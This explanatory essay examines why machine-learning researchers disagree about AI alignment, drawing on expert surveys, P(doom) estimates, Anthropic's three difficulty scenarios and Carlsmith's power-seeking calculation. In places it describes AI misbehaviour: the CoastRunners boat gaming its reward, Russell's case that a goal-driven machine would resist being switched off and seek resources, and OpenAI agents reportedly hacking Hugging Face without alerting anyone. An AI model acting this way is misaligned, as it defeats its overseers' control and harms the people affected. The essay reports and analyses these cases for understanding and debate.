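# Why machine-learning researchers disagree about how hopeful to be on AI alignment, and how pessimistic public warnings are received in the field

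## What the disagreement is about and who takes part in it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check what the system does. Part of this is ordinary engineering, because a system trained to score well on some measure sometimes does so without behaving as its developers wanted. The subject became contentious because leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, and researchers disagree about whether alignment will be good enough by the time it arrives. Optimists about alignment think this is likely and pessimists think it is unlikely, though most people are somewhere in between.

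Expert estimates of the risk vary widely. In 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause an existential catastrophe before 2050, defined as human extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said nobody knows enough to give a figure.

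### A boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what has become a standard example of misalignment. They had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens whatever led to reward. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race, preferably ahead of the others. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a program that scored well would also race well.

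The trained boat turned off into a lagoon instead of finishing the course and went round in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way. It still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could have scored by completing the course normally.

Nothing had malfunctioned, since training rewarded points and the boat collected them. More training of the same kind would presumably have made the boat better at circling. Google DeepMind (2020) later explained that designers often add small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn, and that in this game the added rewards changed which behaviour was optimal.

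The boat poses little danger, and anyone who watches it for ten seconds can see the problem. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it. Alignment researchers worry about cases where watching does not help. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has a very hard time spotting a grandmaster's. If an AI system is much more competent than human experts and pursues goals that conflict with theirs, the experts will have the same difficulty as the novice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models that Amodei now runs, calls this the technical alignment problem.

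Clark and Amodei also saw a problem with their own proposed remedies. One was to train the program on many racing games so that it learns a common-sense notion of what racing games are for. But if driving off the road carries only a small penalty in all of those games, the program may treat it as minor in a new setting where it is serious. Researchers use the term "generalisation" for how a trained system behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on, and a good part of the dispute about alignment is about this behaviour.

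### Difficulty, time and use

Someone who says she is hopeful about alignment is usually reporting only the overall result of several judgements: how hard the technical problem is, how much time remains before superintelligence, and whether developers and governments will use the methods that work, even when those methods are expensive or slow.

Researchers can agree about the technical work on alignment and still disagree about how hopeful to be. Suppose two researchers both think that a reliable way of aligning superintelligence exists and that finding it will take ten years of careful work. The first is optimistic because they expect superintelligence in twenty-five years and think governments will insist on the method once it is found. The second is close to despair because they expect superintelligence in three years, from companies that won't wait for each other.

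Public statements often cover only one of these judgements, but readers assume they cover all three. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that month that he expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if it builds it "without more robust alignment", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This is a strong claim about present methods, but it leaves open whether better ones will be developed before superintelligence is built.

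Opinion about how much time is left shifted sharply in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI speeds up AI development at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with human researchers still in charge of the work. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

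Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argued that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that after the study Christiano spoke of a "material risk" of AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thinks people have revised their forecasts too far. News about the speed of AI progress set off these revisions, so a person could have become much more pessimistic that week without learning anything new about how hard alignment is.

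The technology site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 69.6 percent of them thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That suggests more time for alignment work, but the timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict, and the poll closed before METR published.

Part of the disagreement is about whether people will use what works. In a podcast interview reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic because the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July were less sure that humanity would rally. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive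 pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and political tools for slowing down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

People in the field often reduce all of this to one number, P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The earliest known use seems to be a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site of the rationalist community, where worries about superintelligence were common early on. The term remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn in public. Speakers differ in which event, period and conditions they have in mind, so two people's numbers may not be estimates of the same thing. Hinton, who has put his own at 10 to 20 percent,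 told CNN that anybody who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views* is more useful for the technical question alone. It treats the difficulty of building safe advanced AI as a spectrum from very easy to impossible and divides that spectrum into three scenarios.

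In the optimistic scenario, advanced AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through safety failures, because techniques that existed in 2023 are already largely sufficient. The techniques Anthropic named are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. Even in this scenario, Anthropic expected problems from deliberate misuse, automation and shifts in international power, so someone can be optimistic about alignment and still worry about AI's other effects.

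In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, and preventing it is possible but requires a substantial scientific and engineering effort. Anthropic thought its own research would matter most in this scenario. It covers a wide range, from easier cases where developers keep improving their existing techniques to harder ones where the best hope may be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is computing from its internal workings.

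In the pessimistic scenario, AI alignment is essentially unsolvable because nobody can dictate values to a system more capable than its makers, so such a system should not be built.

Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, which makes it hard for anyone to argue from evidence. The well-behaved models of 2026 fit what optimists predict and, on this account, what some pessimists predict too. Anthropic declined to name a single point on the scale as its own view, though one might suspect a company that sells AI of trying to make the middle look sensible. The scale favors neither side because it measures only difficulty, and somebody in the intermediate range may still expect disaster because the effort will come too late or never be made.

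### The people who disagree

The largest group is machine-learning researchers who publish at the field's main conferences and mostly do not work on alignment. Many of them think a catastrophe is possible but still expect AI to do more good than harm. They tend to worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping control. In the Cybernews poll, respondents most often chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years.

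Alignment researchers at company labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind generally believe that nobody yet knows how to make very powerful systems reliably safe, and that the way to find out is to experiment on the most capable models. Anthropic gives this as part of its case for building such models at all.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known source of strongly pessimistic statements. Its researchers believe that superintelligence built "with our current methods and our current understanding", as MIRI's Aaron Scher put it in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), would go catastrophically wrong. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that time to prevent this is running out. In WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, people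 who share his view argue that machine learning, the method behind the recent progress, has made alignment harder.

Researchers who study AI's present harms, often called the AI ethics camp, include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team. They believe society should deal with the damage AI already does, such as biased hiring systems, mass surveillance and exploitation of workers. Some of them regard talk of a hypothetical superintelligence as a distraction from this damage. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objects in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* that people often argue about extinction without quantifiable evidence.

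Other researchers doubt that anything like superintelligence is close, so they don't see controlling it as an emergency. The most prominent of these sceptics is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. He calls the risk of an AI takeover overblown and considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger, because people will get most of their information through AI.

Only some of these groups fit on Anthropic's scale. Laboratory researchers are spread across the intermediate range. MIRI belongs near the pessimistic end but perhaps not quite at it, because Scher's claim is about current methods and does not imply that the problem is unsolvable in principle. LeCun and Gebru are harder to place, because neither says that alignment is easy. Sceptics may give a very low probability of catastrophe for reasons unrelated to whether alignment techniques work, and a survey that records only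 the probability will count them as optimists. The groups also overlap. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* adds several political factions, from "effective accelerationists" who want AI built faster to populists on the right who want it restrained, but those factions mostly disagree about regulation.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

The newest models in November 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Mowshowitz covers all three in a single weekly newsletter, *AI #195*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios noted in September. By then,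 OpenAI had disclosed that swarms of its agents had worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human, which gave people outside the field a concrete reason for alarm. The argument became public in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which 64 percent of Americans held that view and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important that their government keep AI under human control.

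## What surveys of researchers have found

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducts the longest-running survey of machine-learning researchers on the future of AI. It has run four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, each time writing to people who had recently published at the field's leading venues, so most respondents don't work on alignment. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the latest round, appeared in September 2026, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio has reported its results in some detail.

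Respondents answer many questions, but newspapers mostly quote one, about the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad.

| Round | Responses analysed | Response rate | What respondents put a probability on | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | – | – |
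| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Same as 2016 | 5% | – | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (1,321 on this question) | 15% | Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% | 16.2% | 38–51%, depending on the wording |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Same as 2023 | 10% | 18.3% | 51% (three wordings pooled) |

"High-level machine intelligence", in the first two rows, means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. Respondents to that question divided their probability among five outcomes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 medians as 20 percent for an extremely good long-run effect, 25 percent for good, 20 percent for neutral, 10 percent for bad and 5 percent for extremely bad. These don't add up to 100 because each is the middle answer for a separate outcome. In 2022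 AI Impacts also asked some respondents the later question, and the median was again 5 percent, so the change of question in the table probably doesn't hide a jump in the answers.

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean, which depends on every answer, rose by about two points. People answer this kind of question in round numbers, so a small change in responses can move the median from one round number to the next. In 2024 only 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more. If a few in every hundred had said 5 instead of 10, the median would have stayed below 10.

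The mean is well above the median in both years because a minority gives very high answers. In 2024, 26 percent of respondents gave an answer of 25 percent or more. If nine out of ten researchers say 5 percent and the tenth says 95, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 14 percent. The median is the better guide to what an ordinary machine-learning researcher thinks, while the mean also reflects the views of those who are seriously alarmed. A writer who wants the field to look worried will quote the mean, or the share of respondents above some threshold.

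Most respondents seem to think that AI could turn out well or badly, and they differ in how likely they consider each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 percent of these net optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59 percent of the net pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good ones.

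### What researchers think of the alignment problem

A researcher's estimate of the probability of extinction is a poor measure of how hopeful they are about alignment. Someone who answers 10 percent may be thinking of an AI system that escapes control, or of a terrorist who designs a virus using a system that is aligned in the sense that it obeys its user.

Grace's team has also asked about alignment directly since the first round. Respondents read a passage by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and say whether his argument points at an important problem. Russell worries that designers could build a machine that is excellent at making decisions but give it a goal that leaves out something people care about. The machine would then sacrifice that thing. It would also have a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal.

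In a 2023 survey, more than half of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field, and more than half thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But on the whole they did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

The surveyed researchers' view that alignment is hard and important but can wait makes more sense given how much time they thought they had. Their combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and someone with that date in mind may reasonably expect alignment work to go better once the systems in question are closer. An alignment researcher who expects superintelligence in three years could agree that the problem is hard and important but find it reckless to wait. So at least part of the gap between the wider field and alignment researchers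 may come from their different forecasts, with much less disagreement about whether the problem is real.

Researchers have broadly supported more safety research for some time. In 2016, 47 percent of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. Zhang and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2019 and found 68 percent support. In the December 2024 round, the figure was 72 percent. The share asking for "much more" reached about a third by 2022, over twice the 2016 share, and stayed there in 2023.

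Most of the rise thus seems to have come before ChatGPT and before the public warnings of 2023. The comparison calls for caution, because two teams wrote the questions and respondents in each round said what they wanted relative to the level at the time. Safety research has grown a good deal since 2016, so a researcher who wanted more then and wants more now is asking for a larger amount. The questions also used a broad definition of safety. Zhang and colleagues included work that makes systems more robust and trustworthy, as well as work on getting them to follow their operators' intentions. A researcher who wants self-driving cars to recognise cyclists in the rain could therefore favour more safety research without worrying about superintelligence.

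Another question in the 2024 round comes closer to what alignment researchers worry about. Respondents rated how much concern various possible developments over the next thirty years deserved. For a powerful AI system with badly set goals, 46 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. That is less than half, but a large share for a scenario that many critics treat as science fiction.

### People who work on the risk

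People who work on AI risk tend to give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research, agreed to make their survey answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and their mean was 34 percent. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2033.

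Rob Bensinger of MIRI had run a smaller survey in 2021, published as *Existential risk from AI survey results*. He asked two questions of people who worked on long-term risk from AI, and 44 replied. The first was about existential risk that arises because humanity doesn't do enough technical safety research, and the median answer was 20 percent. The second was about existential risk from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30 percent. The second question is about as close as any survey question has come to asking whether alignment will fail and cause a catastrophe. A commenter who had compared about fifteen earlier estimates was surprised by the results, which would have ranked around fourth highest. As Bensinger had predicted, people at MIRI gave much higher figures than everybody else, so there was a good deal of disagreement even within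 this small group.

The gap between 10 percent and 25 percent may partly reflect who chooses to work on AI safety. Alignment researchers do know the arguments better, but people rarely choose a career in preventing AI catastrophe unless they already find it fairly likely. A group of safety leaders would therefore give high numbers even if years of study had taught them nothing about the odds.

A survey at Harvard suggests that this kind of selection can be strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at an event on whether AI will end humanity answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event began, the median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent range and the mean was 50.5 percent, which made the audience more pessimistic than the leaders of the field. The researchers had added a parenthesis containing the word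 "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and either change could have raised the answers. They also think that self-selection explains part of the difference, since people who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample.

We can't tell from this which group is right, because people who believe in the danger would probably go and work on it whether or not it is real.

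### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

A survey by O'Donovan and colleagues seems to contradict all of the above. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3 percent named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio's article on the AI Impacts results. Readers will conclude that the field considers talk of extinction a fringe preoccupation if they see only this figure, or that half the field is afraid of extinction if they see only the AI Impacts figures.

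The two findings are compatible because people can give only one answer when asked what worries them most. A researcher might think there is a 10 percent chance that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity at some point, and also be certain that fake videos are spoiling elections now. She may well name fake videos as her main concern, and nobody could infer the 10 percent estimate from that answer.

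In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, respondents were less likely to be highly concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals than about several other risks. Only 46 percent thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 percent for AI making false information easier to spread and 77 percent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69 and 72 percent were as concerned about dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian governments controlling their populations, and about growing inequality. Yet the same respondents gave a mean probability of 18 percent to extinction or disempowerment.

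Some people in AI safety say the researchers have their priorities wrong, since a 10 percent chance of losing everything ought to outweigh a certainty of worse elections. But a person's main worry also depends on how close a risk is, how familiar it is from the news and whether they feel able to do something about it. The surveys measure these things together and can't separate them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They judged that if business continues as usual, 18 of the 24 have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical countermeasures in place, five risks stayed above 10 percent, among them dangerous capabilities, environmental harm and the centralisation of power. The study counted as catastrophic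 an outcome such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, so these experts were not necessarily gloomier than AI Impacts' respondents. An outage or a wave of fraud could reach the financial threshold without threatening anyone's survival, so a person could share the experts' view and put the chance of extinction at zero.

Researchers also disagree about what to do. The 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey asked respondents which worldwide pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Of the respondents, 34 percent chose faster development, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower development. Although the typical respondent gave a one in ten chance of catastrophe, two thirds did not think that slowing down would improve the outlook. Support for "much slower" development had risen from 5 to 9 percent in a year.

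The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is weak evidence that researchers have become warier. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers polled favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Events since the earlier survey could naturally have shifted opinion, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and calls from the heads of several AI companies for a slower pace. But Cybernews polled only 103 people, and even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The results are also hard to compare because "what pace would make you most optimistic" and "should companies slow down" are different questions. Measuring how much opinion has changed would take another round of the AI Impacts survey.

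### Who answers

The most common objection to the AI Impacts survey is that most of the researchers contacted never reply. In the top comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Grace's summary of the 2023 results, a reader doubted the value of surveys with a 15 percent response rate. The reader argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently from those who did.

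Grace has answered this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method. In 2023 her team wrote individually to around 20,000 authors and paid participants about $50 each. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so someone who wanted to avoid questions about extinction could not have known from it that the survey included them. About 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

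About 95 percent of people who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey finished it. Grace calculates what the median answer to the extinction question would be if the 5 percent who dropped out had all been the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5 percent of the rest had skipped that question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5 percent.

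This addresses only the people who dropped out. The 85 percent who didn't take part at all are a bigger concern, and Grace has a better argument about them. The survey asked how much thought people had previously given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent said it had been a particular interest, which puts a rough ceiling on the number of AI safety enthusiasts in the sample. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for everyone. If too many worried people in the sample had raised the median, removing them should have lowered it.

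People who dismiss the risk may still be avoiding the surveys. Grace knows of a few who declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10 percent of non-respondents, though she thinks that unlikely. Suppose that researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to answer in 2024 as those who put it lower. Their true share of the field would then be about 34 percent rather than 51, and the median estimate would fall below 10 percent. Even with this considerable distortion, the concern wouldn't be a fringe opinion, since about a third of the field would share it.

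Other biases run the opposite way. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond gave higher odds of extinction. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes of either kind, but they made up only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mentions the possibility that such surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These researchers may expect powerful AI sooner, which could raise or lower their estimates of the danger.

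Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys by Hamilton (2003) in which the median response rate was 26 percent, though the expected rate was nearer 10 percent for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. She points out that O'Donovan and colleagues got 4 percent. They also chose whom to invite by a process she finds opaque, and they apparently excluded 20 percent of the completed questionnaires. For these reasons, the 3 percent figure deserves more suspicion than the AI Impacts results, even though it comes from a larger sample.

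The 2024 round weakens that comparison somewhat. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 percent. It then removed 472 of the responses, or 23 percent, because it had invited those people by mistake. This is a good reason, and a better documented one, but the latest sample is now open to a milder form of the criticisms Grace made of her rival.

### How much the wording matters

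AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks others the same question about every occupation. In the 2024 round, respondents gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2042 for all tasks and by 2098 for all occupations. The two dates ought to be close together, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

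The surveyors say they can't fully explain the 56-year gap, which was even larger in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116. Grace and colleagues mention two differences between the questions that might contribute. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And the people asked about occupations first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest jobs to automate will presumably give a later date for all jobs.

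Mowshowitz is less charitable in *AI Impacts Survey*, asking whether respondents really expect to have AI that is better than people at everything, including AI research, and then to "sit on that for several generations". It seems to him that they chose not to think about it too hard. This may be unfair to individuals, since each person saw only one of the two questions and could not have noticed the clash, but it is hard to dispute as a description of the combined answers.

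Even the format of the answer changes the result. In 2023 some respondents named the year by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50 percent chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave a probability for each of several fixed dates, and their combined answer was 34 years away. To turn such replies into a single forecast, an analyst must also choose how to fit a curve to each person's few numbers and how to combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*.

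These surveys don't show whether the typical machine-learning researcher expects machines to match people in 18 years or in 74. Researchers may have no settled view and form one only when asked. This uncertainty matters to the dispute about alignment, which depends heavily on how long researchers think they have.

Changes over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, since the wording stays nearly the same from round to round. The 50 percent date for all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 round, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Over the same rounds, the date for all occupations moved later, from 2136 to 2164, and then earlier, to 2116 and 2098. Opinion has changed much less on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over research and speed up their own improvement. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument for it about an even chance of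 being broadly correct.

Answers to the extinction question have varied less with wording. In 2023 each respondent got one of three versions of it, along with the question about extremely good and bad outcomes, and the medians were all 5 or 10 percent. The median was 10 percent for the version about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and 5 percent for the general version. These can't both be right, because catastrophes from loss of control are only some of the catastrophes that AI could cause. Separate groups answered the two versions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Presumably a specific scenario seems more likely because it is easier to picture.

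The results for these two versions differed in 2023 by as much as the results for the general version differed between 2023 and 2024, which is another reason not to make much of the doubled median. Zhang and colleagues got a median of only 2 percent in 2019 with a similar question. Across all of these results, the typical researcher's estimate is somewhere between a very small risk and roughly one in ten, and the surveys can't narrow that range much further.

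Some critics suspect that people who write "5 percent" mean a far smaller chance, because researchers have little practice in estimating the probability of rare events. This may well be true of some of the low answers, but it is less plausible for the quarter of respondents who gave 25 percent or more.

Grace calls the numbers rough estimates and doesn't claim they are reliable forecasts. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny. Second, governments deciding whether to speed up AI or regulate it already rely on somebody's guesses about the future, so they might as well hear the guesses of people who know the technology. The first reason seems stronger to me. Knowing how neural networks work doesn't obviously help anyone predict how governments, companies and markets will handle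 them, and Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers may lack forecasting skill.

### Researchers at the leading companies

The AI Impacts samples probably include few of the people who know the most capable systems best. The surveyors find respondents through published papers, and the leading AI companies have published less and less at the venues the surveyors draw from. Portfolio reports that the surveyors expect researchers at these companies to be underrepresented in the 2024 round.

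It isn't clear which way this tilts the results. Employees of AI companies have seen unreleased models and may expect faster progress, which tends to raise people's estimates of the danger. But they have also chosen to build the technology, and many of them own shares in the companies. Other sources on these employees have the opposite weakness from the survey's, because the employees decide whether to be heard. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk, filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has released twelve. It found them through its own contacts. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented and that mainly people with something to say agreed to take part.

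The answers in the latest AI Impacts survey are also nearly two years old. Respondents in December 2024 hadn't seen AI agents break into another company's systems or read METR's findings on how much AI was speeding up its own development.

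## How similar beliefs produce very different probabilities of catastrophe

Surveys at least give the question a set wording. When a researcher gives a P(doom) on a podcast, listeners often have to guess which outcome the probability refers to.

Suppose a researcher with fixed beliefs thinks there is a 60 percent chance that somebody will build superintelligence this century. If that happens, she thinks there is a 25 percent chance that AI systems will permanently take control, and that humanity would die out in half of those cases. If asked for the probability of extinction from misaligned AI before 2100, she should say 7.5 percent. If the question also includes loss of control without extinction, she should say 15 percent. If it also includes people using AI to cause irreparable harm, which she thinks would add 5 percentage points, she should say 20 percent.

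The researcher will say 25 percent if an interviewer assumes superintelligence and asks only about the risk of takeover. That figure averages over what governments might do. She expects a 5 percent risk if they impose strict rules and 45 percent if they don't, and considers the two equally likely. If the interviewer asks what happens if policy stays as it is, she can honestly say 45 percent. Her highest answer is six times her lowest, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

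### What some published estimates cover

Real estimates differ in the same ways. In October 2026 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas, put the probability of doom at 5 to 50 percent, depending on how doom is defined. He counted all kinds of scenarios in which people doom themselves and AI plays a causal role.

In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put extinction and AI takeover at about 20 percent each, with some overlap. Lists of P(doom) figures normally include only the 50 percent figure.

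Yoshua Bengio's figure from the same year was about 20 percent. He based it partly on even odds that AI would match human abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. His number therefore includes misuse and the possibility that the technology doesn't arrive. If catastrophe requires human-level AI, his estimate for a world that has it would presumably be nearer 40 percent. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, said 50 percent in October 2026, assuming somebody creates superintelligence. His views may be quite close to Bengio's, even though his figure is much higher. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent sounds milder than either, but it is for human extinction within a decade.

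In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton explained that his familiar estimate of 10 to 20 percent took his colleagues' views into account, and that his independent impression was above 50 percent. Two people who interpret the same evidence in the same way can therefore report different numbers if only one of them defers to colleagues.

A person may also be unsure of her own probability. Suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 40 percent. Her average is about 20 percent, yet she sees an even chance that there is hardly anything to worry about. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate was about 1.6 percent, and he thought the risk was more likely than not below 3 percent. The average is still the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, but it poorly describes what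 such a person expects to happen.

### Carlsmith's calculation

A probability is easier to interpret when its author shows the steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems outside human control will have permanently disempowered humanity, with catastrophic results for its future. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. His estimate excludes misuse and any misalignment that causes a catastrophe without AI systems seeking power.

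His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column below adds 15 percentage points to his probability for each of the middle four premises.

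| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Middle four raised |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 95% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 55% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 80% |
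| This grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 55% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **14.2%** |

The first result is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. If we assume the systems can be built, the first factor becomes 1 and his 5 percent rises to about 8 percent.

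Both of his lowest figures reflect hopes that many optimists share. He gave only 40 percent to the premise about alignment because he thought it might not be so hard to remove most power-seeking tendencies by training strongly against them, and because ordinary testing should expose many failures before release. He also gave 40 percent to the premise that the damage would grow from a trillion dollars to the end of human control, because a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and the world might well respond in time.

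The total in the raised column is nearly three times as high, although no single change looks large. If Carlsmith gives a premise 40 percent and a colleague gives it 55, both think it could go either way, and they might not notice that they disagree until they compare totals. Each may then suspect the other of having a completely different view of AI. Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises and got totals from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

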